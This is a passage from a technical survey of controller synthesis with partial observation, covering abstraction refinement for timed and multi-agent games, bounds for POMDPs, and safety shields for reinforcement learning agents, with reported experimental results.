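Finding such predicates is hard in general. Dimitrova reports that Bouyer and colleagues proved in 2003 that timed control with partial observation is undecidable, and that later work extended the result to safety requirements for controllers that may not take infinitely many actions in a finite time. The problem becomes decidable if the user fixes the observations in advance, either by supplying a finite list of predicates or by fixing the controller's granularity, meaning its clocks, the smallest unit of time it can measure and the largest value with which it can compare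 each clock.

Even with a fixed granularity, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, according to Finkbeiner and Peter in *Template-based Controller Synthesis for Timed Systems*. They make it PSPACE-complete by having the user supply a template, a controller whose structure is fixed except for some open parameters.

Dimitrova shows by example that the constants in the plant's description may not include the ones needed. In her example, a plant follows one of two hidden routes. The first has three stages of 2 to 3 time units each, and the second has two stages of at most 2 each. The plant therefore arrives after 6 to 9 units by the first route and after at most 4 by the second. The controller observes the arrival and must respond differently depending on the route. The predicate y ≤ 4 separates the routes, but no constant in the plant exceeds 3, and comparisons with constants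 of 3 or less cannot distinguish an arrival at 3.5 from one at 7.

Action points can also exceed every constant in the plant. Suppose a part passes unseen through five stages of 2 to 3 time units each, and the controller must pick it up during the last two. The part may enter the fourth stage as late as time 9 and leave the fifth as early as time 10, so the controller must act between times 9 and 10.

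### Searching for decision predicates and action points

The refinement loop so far assumes finitely many actions, but a controller with a clock can choose any of infinitely many moments to act. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner model this as an await-time game. On its turn, the controller can act at once, stay idle, reset some of its own clocks, or announce an action and the clock value at which to carry it out. The environment then moves until the action happens or the controller observes a change. The environment may also insert steps in which nothing happens, so the controller cannot gain information by counting steps that a real controller could not observe.

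The method solves this game with two nested loops.

1. Start with an empty set of action points. The controller can no longer choose an arbitrary time. If it announces a delayed action, the environment decides when the action happens, at or before the next action point. To act exactly at an action point, the controller stays idle until then and acts at once.
2. Group the states by predicates and solve the resulting finite game. If the controller wins, stop.
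3. If it loses, check the counterexample with the action points held fixed. If it is spurious, add predicates by the methods of the earlier sections, including decision predicates found by interpolation, and return to step 2.
4. If it is real for these action points, check whether it would still defeat a controller that could choose its times freely. If so, the controller loses the original game, and the method stops.
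5. Otherwise, compute times that defeat the counterexample, add them as action points and return to step 2.

Step 1 weakens the controller and strengthens the environment, so a win in the simpler game carries over to the original one.

Step 4 needs a formula with quantifiers, because nobody can list every possible time. For a single delayed action, it has the form

for every time c that the controller may choose, there is a reply by the environment that leads to an error.

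If this is false, some c is safe against every reply in the tree, and a solver can find it. In the conveyor belt example, c = 10.5 is such a time once the controller knows which piston to use.

In longer games, the best c may depend on what the controller has observed, so the solver must find a function from observations to times. The method first looks for a function that uses only one constant, then two, and so on, and this search may never end. In one of Dimitrova's examples, the controller must act exactly one time unit after the present moment, and the only clock it can read, x, may show any value from 0 to 5. The right time is the current value of x plus 1, which can take infinitely many values. If the controller could reset a second clock at the present moment, the single action point 1 would be enough. The method does not add clocks, so the user must decide how many the controller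 has.

### Comparison with a fixed unit of time

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner describe the only earlier way of finding observations as a brute-force search, which tries time units of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on until the controller wins. The search never ends if no unit is fine enough.

Their experiments do not run the whole search. They compare their prototype with UPPAAL-TIGA, a tool for timed games, on two problems, a box-painting plant and a brick-sorting plant. They give UPPAAL-TIGA one suitable time unit for each problem. To make precise timing harder, they add a number N to every positive constant in the plant, so the controller has to hit a short interval after a long wait. The table gives the times from Dimitrova's dissertation, which used a 30-minute time limit.

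| N | Painting, refinement | Painting, fixed unit | Bricks, refinement | Bricks, fixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.5 s | 0.2 s | 24.7 s | 0.04 s |
| 100 | 29.3 s | 3.9 s | 25.2 s | 2.6 s |
| 1,000 | 29.2 s | 340.0 s | 23.8 s | 303.8 s |
| 10,000 | 52.7 s | Over the limit | 24.2 s | Over the limit |
| 100,000 | 50.9 s | Over the limit | 25.3 s | Over the limit |

A controller with a fixed unit has to count units to measure a long wait, so its strategy grows with the constants. Refinement needs only two action points for painting and three for bricks, whatever N is. Its largest abstract games have at most 573 states for painting and exactly 1,175 for bricks.

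UPPAAL-TIGA started with a suitable unit instead of having to search for one, so a full enumeration could only have taken longer. But adding N makes the waits longer without making the decisions more complicated, which suits refinement best. On the original plants, UPPAAL-TIGA with the fixed unit was hundreds of times faster than refinement. The conveyor-belt example was similar, with refinement taking 87.2 seconds and UPPAAL-TIGA taking 0.2 seconds.

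A further test separates the effort of finding predicates from the effort of using them. *Controllers with Minimal Observation Power (Application to Timed Systems)*, by Bulychev, Cassez and colleagues, describes a tool they built to solve timed games for a given set of predicates. Dimitrova ran it on the plants with N = 10,000, using three sets of predicates.

| Predicates given to the tool | Painting | Bricks |
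|---|---|---|
| All those found by refinement | 2.8 s | 1.4 s |
| A minimal sufficient subset of them | 0.2 s | 0.8 s |
| The fixed time unit | Out of memory after 35 minutes | Out of memory after 17 minutes |

Most of the refinement method's time therefore goes into the search. Once the right predicates are known, the games are easy.

### Minimal sets and cheapest sets

The same test shows that the refinement method does not find minimal sets. It produced five observable predicates for each plant, but two are enough for painting and three for bricks. On the conveyor belt it ended with three action points, although the solution above uses one. Dimitrova attributes the surplus to the choice of counterexamples, since each refinement removes whichever tree the solver returned, and a later refinement may make the earlier predicates unnecessary.

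Bulychev and colleagues study how to choose among predicates. The user supplies a finite set of candidate predicates and a cost for each subset, and adding a predicate to a subset must never lower its cost. A subset's cost need not be the sum of its predicates' costs, so the user can account for one camera supplying several predicates.

The algorithm picks a subset and solves the game for it. If the controller wins, the algorithm discards every subset that costs at least as much. If the controller loses, the algorithm discards that subset's smaller subsets, because the controller would also lose with less information. It repeats this until no candidates remain.

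The saving can be large, but the number of subsets still doubles with each candidate predicate. Even deciding whether any subset remains after a series of tests is NP-complete. The tool also saves work once it has solved the game for a large set of predicates, because it can start from that knowledge game when solving for a smaller set instead of going back to the original timed system.

In one case study, two railway tracks merge on a bridge. Each track has two signals, and the designer can put a train detector at any of the four. A timer that measures two time units is also available. The controller must keep the trains from meeting on the bridge without stopping either for more than two units. The cheapest solution uses the timer and only the detectors at the second signals. When the later train reaches its second signal, the controller holds it there for two units.

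The five candidates have 32 subsets. Trying the expensive subsets first took about eight games and 10 minutes on average, while trying the cheap ones first took about 22 games and an hour. Starting with the expensive subsets took 78 minutes without reuse, so most of the advantage came from reuse.

In another case study, more precise timers cost more. A conveyor processes light boxes in 1 to 2 time units per step and heavy ones in 4 to 5, and the controller must move each box on within 3 units after its step is finished. The controller needs a timer and two sensors, one for a box's arrival and one for its weight. Each sensor costs 1. A timer with a unit of 1 costs 3, one with a unit of 2 costs 2, and one with a unit of 3 costs 1. The timer with a unit of 3 is enough, because the controller can move light boxes every 3 units and heavy ones every 6. The total cost is then 3, compared with 5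 for the most precise timer.

These solutions are optimal only among the candidates on the list. A designer could use refinement to generate candidates and then select the cheapest sufficient subset, as Dimitrova suggests, but this would still miss any cheaper predicate that refinement never generated. Removing the restriction to a finite list makes the problem undecidable. Bulychev and colleagues prove this even when the candidates only compare clocks with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and costs are ignored.

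They also assume that the controller pays for a sensor once and then uses it throughout. They mention work by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger on a related problem, in which the controller switches sensors on and off during play to save energy.

### When a sensor cannot measure the predicate exactly

Fu and colleagues conclude that a sensor that reliably measures one decimal place would suffice, because no constant in their final predicates has more than one decimal place. This works for comparisons with constants if the readings are exact to that decimal place. But the predicates also include comparisons between two variables, such as whether an obstacle is further left than the robot. These contain no constant from which to infer how precisely the robot must measure the two positions when they are close together.

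Refinement can also find thresholds that leave no room for measurement errors. In the Sensors game from the previous section, the robot must go east from y = 1.5 and south from y = 2, and either move works in between. With the prototype's threshold of 1.5, the robot goes east if it reads 1.5 and south if it reads more. If the sensor can be off by 0.1, it may show 1.6 at y = 1.5, and the robot may then move south to y = 0, where the door is closed.

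A threshold of 1.75 would tolerate any error below 0.25. Both thresholds are correct when readings are exact, but the interpolation procedure does not favour the safer one. The conveyor belt example has the same weakness. The predicate y ≥ 7 misclassifies a box of type 2 if the clock runs slightly slow, while y ≥ 6.5 allows an error of almost half a second either way.

A designer can avoid this by including the error in the game. The environment may then choose any reading within e of y, instead of copying y into the sensor variable. With e = 0.2, the sensor shows between 1.3 and 1.7 when y = 1.5 and between 1.8 and 2.2 when y = 2, so every correct threshold must now lie between these ranges. A controller that wins this game tolerates every error up to 0.2. With e = 0.25, a reading of 1.75 fits both positions, so the loss is real and the robot needs a more accurate sensor.

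This treats every error within the bound as possible, regardless of how likely it is. Fu and colleagues suggest stochastic games with partial observation for studying sensor accuracy, but leave them to future work. Dimitrova also leaves open how the choice of observation predicates affects a timed controller's robustness.

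## Bounding the answer with games of more or less information

Analysis with knowledge sets is exact but takes a lot of computation. A second family of methods avoids knowledge sets by solving two easier games that bound the answer, one with more information than the real game and one with less.

- In the full-observation game, the controller sees the whole state.
- In the current-observation game, the controller must choose its action from the latest observation alone. Each time, the environment may swap the hidden state for any other non-error state that produces the same observation.

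The full-observation game gives an optimistic answer, and the current-observation game gives a pessimistic one. The ordinary backward computation solves both games. For the current-observation game, it needs only one controller position per observation, because the environment can choose the hidden state again at every turn.

### Why the bounds hold

A controller that sees everything can still play any observation-based strategy. If such a strategy wins the real game, it also wins the full-observation game. So if the controller cannot win the full-observation game, it cannot win the real game.

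If the controller wins the current-observation game, it also wins the real game. A winning strategy in the current-observation game needs no memory, so it assigns one action to each observation, and the controller can use it in the real game too. Every resulting play is also a possible play of the current-observation game, in which the environment always leaves the hidden state as it is. Since the strategy wins against all choices of the environment, the play contains no error.

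The bounds do not settle the answer when the controller wins with full observation but loses with the current observation alone. This happens with both versions of the robot.

| Game | Full observation | Current observation | Real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-state game with an avoidable error | Win | Win | Win |
| Robot that must be through the door after three moves | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Robot without the sensor yo | Win | Loss | Loss |
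| Robot with the sensor yo | Win | Loss | Win |

The robot with the sensor loses the current-observation game because it needs memory to win. The bounds are therefore the same with and without the sensor, although the robot wins the real game only with the sensor.

Remembering one fact can be enough for the controller to win the current-observation game. Suppose the controller sees a red or green card, which then disappears. The hidden state is A or B after red, and A or C after green. The three states look the same. Action a is unsafe only in C, and action b is unsafe only in B, so the controller wins the original game by playing a after red and b after green. It loses the current-observation game, because the environment can choose C as the hidden state if the controller plays a, and B if it plays b. The controller wins that game too if each position also records the colour of the last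 card.

Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, apply the same reasoning to the opponent's information in games that involve chance. A player who wins against an opponent who sees everything also wins against one who sees less. However, the strategies in a comparison game can be harder to carry out. A player who sees everything but may not randomize can need memory that grows as a tower of exponentials to reach a target with positive probability against an opponent with partial sight. If instead the player has partial sight and the opponent sees everything, exponential memory is enough. The full-observation game above avoids this problem because both players see the whole state.

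### True, false or undefined for a team

A single abstract model can also give both bounds. Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone (2022) build such a model in *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems*, for teams whose agents each see a different part of the state. They write requirements in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), whose formulas express claims such as "this team has a strategy to reach the goal".

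Teams are harder to analyse than a single controller because the right action for one agent depends on what its teammates will do. Their actions depend in turn on what they have seen and what they expect of the first agent. A knowledge set for each agent does not capture this dependence. According to *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), the problem is undecidable if the agents remember everything they have seen, but at most PSPACE-complete if they are memoryless.

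Belardinelli and colleagues replace the team's partial views with a shared full view of a coarser model.

1. Two states belong to the same group if a chain of states connects them and, at each link, some member of the team cannot tell the two states apart.
2. A basic fact is true in a group if it holds in all the group's states, false if it holds in none, and undefined otherwise.
3. To show that a formula is true, the team may use only actions that work from every state in a group, while its opponents get all the may transitions.
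4. To show that a formula is false, the team may use any action that works from some state in the group, while its opponents get only the must transitions.

If neither test succeeds, the formula is undefined.

A true verdict carries over to the original model because any two states that an agent confuses lie in the same group, so a strategy that picks one action per group never relies on a distinction the agent cannot make. The may transitions also cover everything that can happen in the original model. A false verdict carries over because the abstract team can imitate any strategy of the real team, but the abstract opponents defeat it with moves that work from every state in a group, and the real opponents can make the same moves.

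### The train gate

In Belardinelli and colleagues' example, two trains and a controller each choose left or right. A train can cross if its choice matches the controller's, and the controller may then carry out the crossing or ask for new choices. The property to check is that train 1 and the controller can agree on left and then complete the crossing before play returns to the start. It holds because both can choose left and the controller can then carry out the crossing.

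Four of the model's eight states matter here.

| State | Train 1 | Train 2 | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Left | Left | Left |
| s₂ | Left | Right | Left |
| s₃ | Right | Left | Right |
| s₄ | Right | Right | Right |

Train 1 cannot see train 2's choice, so it confuses s₁ with s₂ and s₃ with s₄. The controller cannot tell which train agreed with it, so it confuses s₂ with s₃. This chain of confusions puts all four states in one group, although neither team member confuses s₁ with s₄. "Train 1 and the controller agree on left" holds in only two of the four states, so it is undefined in the group, which makes the whole formula undefined there too.

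To find the cause, the algorithm builds an automaton that accepts exactly the paths on which the formula has no definite value. It follows one of these paths to a failure state, which is a group where some part of the formula is undefined even though all of its components are defined. In the example, the failure state is the group of four states.

Splitting this group carelessly could let an agent act on a difference it cannot see. The algorithm therefore keeps two states together if some team member confuses them and took the same action to reach both from the same earlier group, or if both must stay with the same third state. Train 1 chose left in both s₁ and s₂, so these stay together, and so do s₃ and s₄, where it chose right. The controller confuses s₂ with s₃ but chose left in one and right in the other, so the group can split into {s₁, s₂} and {s₃, s₄}. The formula is true in the refined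 model.

### Why some answers stay undefined

The procedure never gives a wrong answer. It always stops, because each refinement splits a group of states and there are finitely many states. But no algorithm can solve the problem for every team, so the procedure must sometimes end with "undefined".

This can happen even with a single agent, even though safety games with one agent are decidable. The procedure runs in polynomial time for ATL, but no polynomial-time algorithm solves every safety game with imperfect information.

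The card game shows how it fails. States A and B must stay together because both can follow a red card after the same action, and A and C must stay together because both can follow a green one. The rule about a third state then requires B and C to stay together, so the group {A, B, C} never splits and the result remains undefined. The real controller wins because its knowledge set is {A, B} after red and {A, C} after green. These sets overlap, but groups in the abstract model never do.

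Belardinelli and colleagues tested their tool on 7,000 random models, 1,000 of each size. They first tried completely random models, but most of these needed no refinement, so they added random states and transitions to the train example instead. The running time grew roughly with the square of the number of states. Because all the models extend one small example, the results are weak evidence of how often refinement succeeds on other models.

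A second test concerns voters and a coercer who may punish them. It compares the tool with an earlier method that tries several limits on how many steps the agents can remember.

| Voters | Waiting steps before the coercer decides | Three-valued abstraction | Limited memory, limits 7 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 135 s | 3 to 18 s |
| 2 | 10 | 144 s | Over two hours at every limit |
| 3 | 6 | 3,508 s | 8 to 1,503 s |
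| 3 | 10 | 3,915 s | Over two hours at every limit |

Longer waits hardly affect the abstraction's running time, but an extra voter makes it about 26 times slower. Both methods found the property false wherever they gave a definite answer. The abstraction reached a definite answer without refinement, so these times do not measure the refinement step. On the train example, the limited-memory method returned "undefined".

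In *Agent-Based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn present another three-valued method, which refines predicates with interpolants and can handle infinitely many states. To keep checking manageable, they let an agent act differently in states that look the same to it, and they note that ATL formulas then have the same truth values as under full information. A "true" verdict on a strategy is therefore only an optimistic bound for agents that must act on what they see.

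### When the environment is random

If the environment moves at random instead of working against the controller, the goal can be a high probability of success rather than certainty. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In each step the controller picks an action, the system moves to a next state with known probabilities, and the controller receives an observation. The controller's knowledge is a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states. Even a finite POMDP can have infinitely many beliefs, and Chatterjee and Doyen note that no algorithm can always decide whether the controller can reach a target with probability at least 1/2.

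The comparison games now bound a probability, and the bounds can be far apart. Suppose the robot without the sensor starts at y = 0 or y = 1 with probability 1/2 each. Each plan succeeds from at most one of these starts, so the best success probability is 1/2. The full-observation game gives an upper bound of 1, and the current-observation game gives a lower bound of 0.

In *Motion Planning under Partial Observability using Game-Based Abstraction*, Winterer, Junges and colleagues use the current-observation game to compute a lower bound, assuming that the controller always sees its own position and any collision. The controller picks an action for the current observation, a second player picks any hidden state that fits that observation, and chance determines the next state from there.

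Winterer, Junges and colleagues (2017), in *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions*, prove that the controller's strategy does at least as well in the POMDP as in the game. One way to see this is to let the second player pick each hidden state with the probability the controller's belief assigns to it, so that observations occur with the same probabilities as in the POMDP. An adversarial second player can only lower the probability of success.

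In the experiments, a robot must reach the opposite corner of a room without colliding with a vacuum cleaner that moves at random. The robot sees the cleaner only when it is within three cells. The table compares the game with a direct POMDP solver and with the upper bound from full observation, for rooms without obstacles.

| Room | States in the game | Time to solve the game | Lower bound | POMDP solver | Upper bound |
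|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 6,124 | 0.6 s | 0.9740 | 0.9882 in 176 s | 0.9882 |
| 5 × 6 | 8,058 | 0.5 s | 0.9785 | 0.9945 in 4,215 s | 0.9945 |
| 6 × 6 | 10,592 | 1.9 s | 0.9830 | Out of memory | 0.9970 |
| 30 × 30 | 477,824 | 303 s | 0.9921 | Timed out | 0.9999 |
| 50 × 50 | 1,395,184 | 3,130 s | 0.9921 | Timed out | Out of memory |

In the two smallest rooms listed, the POMDP solver's value equals the upper bound. The robot's limited view therefore doesn't measurably lower the value there, and the gap between the bounds comes entirely from the game's pessimistic assumptions. In the larger rooms, the true value's position between the bounds is unknown.

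### Refining with history

The lower bound is pessimistic because, when the cleaner is out of sight, the second player can place it anywhere the robot cannot see, even if it could not have moved there. In corridors four cells wide, the robot can therefore meet the same cleaner again and again. The lower bound falls from 0.9228 for a corridor 40 cells long to 0.8343 for one of 100 cells.

Winterer and colleagues add information that the robot could have remembered, such as the cleaner's last visible position and the number of moves since. They do this because just splitting the positions where the cleaner is out of sight would make the robot's strategy depend on where the hidden cleaner is. With the added information, the cleaner may reappear only at positions it could have reached in that time. To save space, they also use a version that divides the room into regions and records which ones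 might contain the cleaner. This record is a coarse knowledge set, much like the blocks of locations in Bharadwaj and colleagues' surveillance game.

With regions, the lower bound is 0.9799 at all four corridor lengths tested, against an upper bound of 0.999. In the longest corridor, the number of states rises only from 130,920 to 140,860, but the solving time rises from 157 to 629 seconds. Adding history never lowers the bound, because it only takes options away from the second player.

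Refinement by counterexamples also exists for POMDPs. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (2017) presents a sound and complete method for part of a probabilistic temporal logic, but Winterer and colleagues report that no implementation is available.

### Starting from full information and removing the cheats

One can also start optimistically by solving a system as if every player saw everything, and then exclude strategies that use hidden facts, as Giro and Rabe (2012) do in *Verification of Partial-Information Probabilistic Systems Using Counterexample-Guided Refinements*.

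In their example, player A tosses a coin with sides 0 and 1, and player B tosses another and hides the result. A then guesses whether the two coins agree. The players repeat this forever, and B wins if A ever guesses wrong. Each guess is right with probability 1/2 whatever A does, so B eventually wins with probability 1. With full information, A can see B's coin and always guess correctly, so the first analysis gives B a winning probability of 0.

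The method proceeds as follows.

1. Solve the full-information system and take the best strategy.
2. Look for two histories that appear the same to a player but after which the strategy makes that player choose differently. If there are none, the strategy is legitimate and its value is exact.
3. Otherwise, change the model so that the player must make the choice one step earlier, and return to step 1.

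In the example, after the first refinement, whenever A tosses a 0 it must choose its guess before B tosses. A can still cheat after tossing a 1, but with probability 1 it will toss a 0 infinitely often, and each time its guess fails with probability 1/2. A single refinement therefore gives the exact answer, 1.

A player whose choice depends only on what it has already seen loses nothing by committing early, so the refinements never change the true value. Giro and Rabe also let a strategy keep some conflicts if removing them cannot change the result, for instance when the outcome at one of the two states is already certain.

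With a suitable choice of which conflicts to remove, the results provably converge to the true minimum probability of reaching a set of states. If these are the error states, this covers safety against a random environment. However, there is no known way to tell how close the current bound is to the true minimum. For maximum probabilities, no such convergence is possible, because it would make an undecidable approximation problem decidable.

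All the experiments concern maximum probabilities, so the convergence theorem does not cover them. The table shows the results of a rule that removes the conflict with the shortest history first.

| System | States at first | States at the end | First bound | Last bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous messages, 3 senders | 109 | 6,393 | 1.00 | 0.40, exact | 6 s |
| Anonymous messages, 4 senders | 237 | 163,634 | 1.00 | 0.30, exact | 530 s |
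| Fair service, 20 services | 6,600 | 6,978 | 1.00 | 0.23, exact | 197 s |
| Prisoners and light bulb, 3 prisoners, 4 steps | 712 | 2,376,731 | 0.44 | 0.30, exact | 2,973 s |
| Prisoners and light bulb, 3 prisoners, 5 steps | 1,042 | 5,774,983 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 16,762 s |

The bounds improve greatly, but the model can grow more than 3,000-fold. In the last row, the method reached its eight-hour limit, and the time listed is when it found its last bound. The rule with the convergence guarantee did worse than the shortest-history rule on some systems. With four senders, it had reached only 0.55 after 20,050 seconds, whereas the shortest-history rule found the exact value in under 540 seconds.

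### Comparison with knowledge-set refinement

Dimitrova and Finkbeiner's loop refines an approximation of the knowledge game itself, so it can prove either a win or a real loss for a single controller. The other methods refine different things and fail in different ways.

| Method | What it refines | What it can prove | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-observation game with history | What the controller remembers | A win, or a lower bound on its probability | An impossible jump can look like a blind spot |
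| Three-valued abstraction | Disjoint groups of states | A win or a loss for a team | A win that needs overlapping knowledge sets stays undefined |
| Full information with cheats removed | How early players must commit | An optimistic bound, or the exact value | A cheating strategy can make missing information seem harmless |
| Knowledge sets built from predicates | Predicates | A win or a real loss for one controller | An unlikely error counts as much as a likely one |

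One of Winterer and colleagues' experiments shows the difficulty with impossible jumps. Two rooms meet at a doorway that the robot cannot see through, and the lower bound is 0.5127 while the upper bound is 0.9999. Adding two cameras near the doorway raises the lower bound to 0.9978 but doubles the number of states. This proves that the cameras are sufficient, but the robot may not need them, since a longer memory might also have raised the bound. In a safety game, the tree formula would separate these two explanations for each counterexample by testing whether hidden states that fit the same observations can really produce the errors.

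The knowledge-set loop has the opposite weakness, because it does not distinguish a robot that rarely fails from one that nearly always crashes. In the 5 × 5 room, even a robot that sees everything reaches its goal safely with probability only 0.9882. If the cleaner counts as an opponent, that robot loses the game, and no sensor can change the result. The loss is correct if the robot must succeed with certainty.

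## Shields for agents with partial or noisy sensing

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from experience which actions earn the most reward, so it has to try some bad actions to find out that they are bad. A shield blocks the agent's unsafe actions while the agent runs. It doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so the same shield can protect a neural network, a hand-written program or a human operator.

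A shield with full state information can allow an action whenever every possible next state is in the winning region. With imperfect information, it has to use knowledge sets instead.

### From winning knowledge sets to allowed actions

Before the agent starts, a solver computes which knowledge sets are winning. The shield starts from the knowledge set for the first observation, then repeats three steps.

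1. For each action a, compute Post(K, a), the states that could follow from the current knowledge set K, and split them by the next observation.
2. Allow a only if every resulting set is winning.
3. When the agent has acted and the next observation o has arrived, replace K with Post(K, a) ∩ o.

This shield is the weakest winning strategy described earlier. If the first knowledge set is winning, the agent never reaches an error or runs out of allowed actions, and the shield blocks an action only if no strategy could guarantee safety afterwards.

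For the robot with the sensor yo, the first reading reveals y. If the reading is 1, the shield allows only east until the robot is through the door. If the reading is 0, the robot must go north once before the door. The shield lets the agent choose when, and blocks east only at x = 4 if the robot has not yet gone north.

### Why checking each state separately fails

To reduce computation, one can solve only the full-observation game instead of computing the winning knowledge sets. The shield then allows an action if it is safe in each possible state considered separately.

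This rule lets the robot without the sensor go east twice. At x = 4, it must go north if y = 0 and east if y = 1. It can't detect which value y has, so the shield can't allow any move and the robot is stuck.

No shield could help this robot, because it has no winning strategy from the start. But the rule that takes less computation can also make an agent lose a game it could have won. Suppose the robot has five moves instead of four, and a sensor for y that works only at x = 0 and takes one move to use. The robot can win by reading y first, so the correct shield allows only that action at the start. The rule that takes less computation also allows east, because a robot that could see y could still win afterwards. Once the robot has gone east, it has no time to return to the sensor, and the shield eventually runs out of actions to allow.

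A shield must check that the set of possible next states is winning. Checking only that each state in the set is winning takes less computation, but it is not sufficient. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, point out that winning strategies for two knowledge sets can be combined into one that wins from both, because the controller knows which set it has. Winning strategies for two individual states may not combine, because the controller may be unable to tell the states apart.

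With the sensor yo, the rule that needs less computation works if the shield remembers the first reading, because each knowledge set then contains a single state. A shield that uses only the current reading gets stuck at x = 4, where yo is 0 for every value of y.

### Shielding a learning agent

Junges and colleagues compute winning knowledge sets for POMDPs, which are models with random moves and hidden states. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) combined shields based on these sets with deep reinforcement learning. They knew of no earlier work that had done so.

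The belief support, or knowledge set, is the set of states to which the agent's belief assigns positive probability. If the agent must avoid errors with certainty and reach a goal with probability 1, whether it can succeed depends only on the support. Building the shield therefore requires knowing which moves and readings are possible, but not how likely they are.

Junges and colleagues avoid building the whole knowledge game, which can be exponentially large. Their algorithm works backwards from the goal. It uses a logic solver to look for simple strategies that lead safely into the region already known to be winning, and adds to that region the supports from which it finds one. This works on models with billions of supports. If the search misses some winning supports, the shield is still safe but blocks more than necessary.

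Carr and colleagues include a goal because a shield that blocks every action would satisfy their definition if the agent only had to avoid unsafe states. The shield cannot force the agent to move towards the goal. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action reaches the goal with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long this takes.

They tested the shields on six grid games with five learning algorithms. The table shows the average number of episodes with an error, out of 5,000, for one of these algorithms, REINFORCE.

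| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Giving the agent its knowledge set without a shield did not prevent errors. The set shows where the agent may be, but the agent still has to learn which actions are dangerous there.

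The shield can also speed up learning. In a maze with traps, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps without a shield. With one, it reaches the exit after about 47 steps, so it finds the reward it is supposed to learn from. The benefit is smaller in a game where the agent must evade a faster robot, with random moves leading to the exit in about 1% of episodes without a shield and 8% with one.

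Blocking actions barely affects the agent's performance in the evasion game, because the agent usually has an equally good alternative. At one point the shield blocks both south and east, so the agent scans the grid instead, which shrinks its knowledge set.

### Building the shield in parts

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) handles larger models by dividing them into parts, such as the four quadrants of a grid, and computing a separate shield for each part. Each local shield accounts for only the possible states in its own part, and the agent may take an action only if all the local shields allow it.

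A theorem guarantees that the allowed actions never lead to an error, provided that the parts cover all states and each part includes the starting states that lie in it, but it does not guarantee that any action remains. Suppose we divide the robot game into states with y ≤ 0 and states with y ≥ 1. At x = 4, after two moves, the first local shield allows only north and the second blocks north, so the robot has no allowed action. Checking every state separately is the extreme case of such a division. A good division therefore keeps together states that the agent is likely to confuse.

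The next table compares computing times for a single shield and for local shields. For each game, it shows the largest model that the single shield could handle and the next larger one. The time limit was 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

| Game | States in the whole model | One shield | Local shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| | 401 | Over the limit | 1,605 s |
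| Rover with limited fuel | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| | 4,609 | Over the limit | 860 s |
| Evading a robot | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| | 16,391 | Over the limit | 1,609 s |
| Intercepting a robot | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| | 49,235 | Over the limit | 4,601 s |

The paper claims a two-orders-of-magnitude improvement in environment size, but in each pair of models whose sizes it lists, the larger has only 1.6 to 5.1 times as many states as the smaller. Local shields also solved an even larger evasion game, but the paper does not give its size.

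Agents with local shields made no errors. During learning, they reached the goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After learning, both groups reached it in 95% of runs. The designer still has to choose the division by hand.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses a similar division for an agent that plans by simulating possible futures. The shield can remove unsafe actions before the simulation starts or reject them as the simulation reaches them.

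### Certain and probabilistic guarantees

The shields described so far rely on sensor readings to rule out states. A neural network that estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image may give almost any estimate at almost any position, even if most of those estimates are rare. Its readings then rule out very little, and the knowledge set may stay too large for any action to be safe.

Suppose the sensor yo is correct when y = 0 but shows 0 instead of 1 in 1% of cases when y = 1. After a first reading of 0, both starts are possible, so no strategy is certain to succeed. But if both starts were equally likely, the probability that y = 0 is now

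0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99.

A designer who accepts a 5% risk could let the robot go north. To calculate the risk, the designer needs the sensor's error rate and the probabilities of the two starting states. Guaranteeing safety with certainty requires only the set of possible states.

A popular rule for probabilistic shields, the δ-shield, blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest action available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this rule does not limit the total risk, even if the shield sees the full state. It may allow two successive actions that each look acceptable but together exceed the limit.

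They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total risk and avoid interfering with every safe agent. In their example, the limit is 0.5, and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and a bad action that leads to an error. An agent that takes the bad action in only one of the states stays within the limit, while an agent that takes it in both always fails. When the agent chooses the bad action in the first state, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the second, so it must either block some safe agents or let an unsafe one through. This problem does not arise when the shield must rule out errors with certainty, because an action that can lead to an unavoidable error is then unsafe whatever the agent does elsewhere.

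### Shields from conformal prediction

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) uses a method that does not need a model of how images arise. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's single answer into a set of answers. The designer tests the classifier on labelled images that were not used to train it. These tests determine how large the sets must be to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee holds if the test images and later images are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter.

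The conformal shield allows an action only if a full-observation shield allows it in every state in the predicted set. It applies the state-by-state rule to the latest image and ignores what earlier images showed about the position. It can also leave the agent stuck, for the same reason as before.

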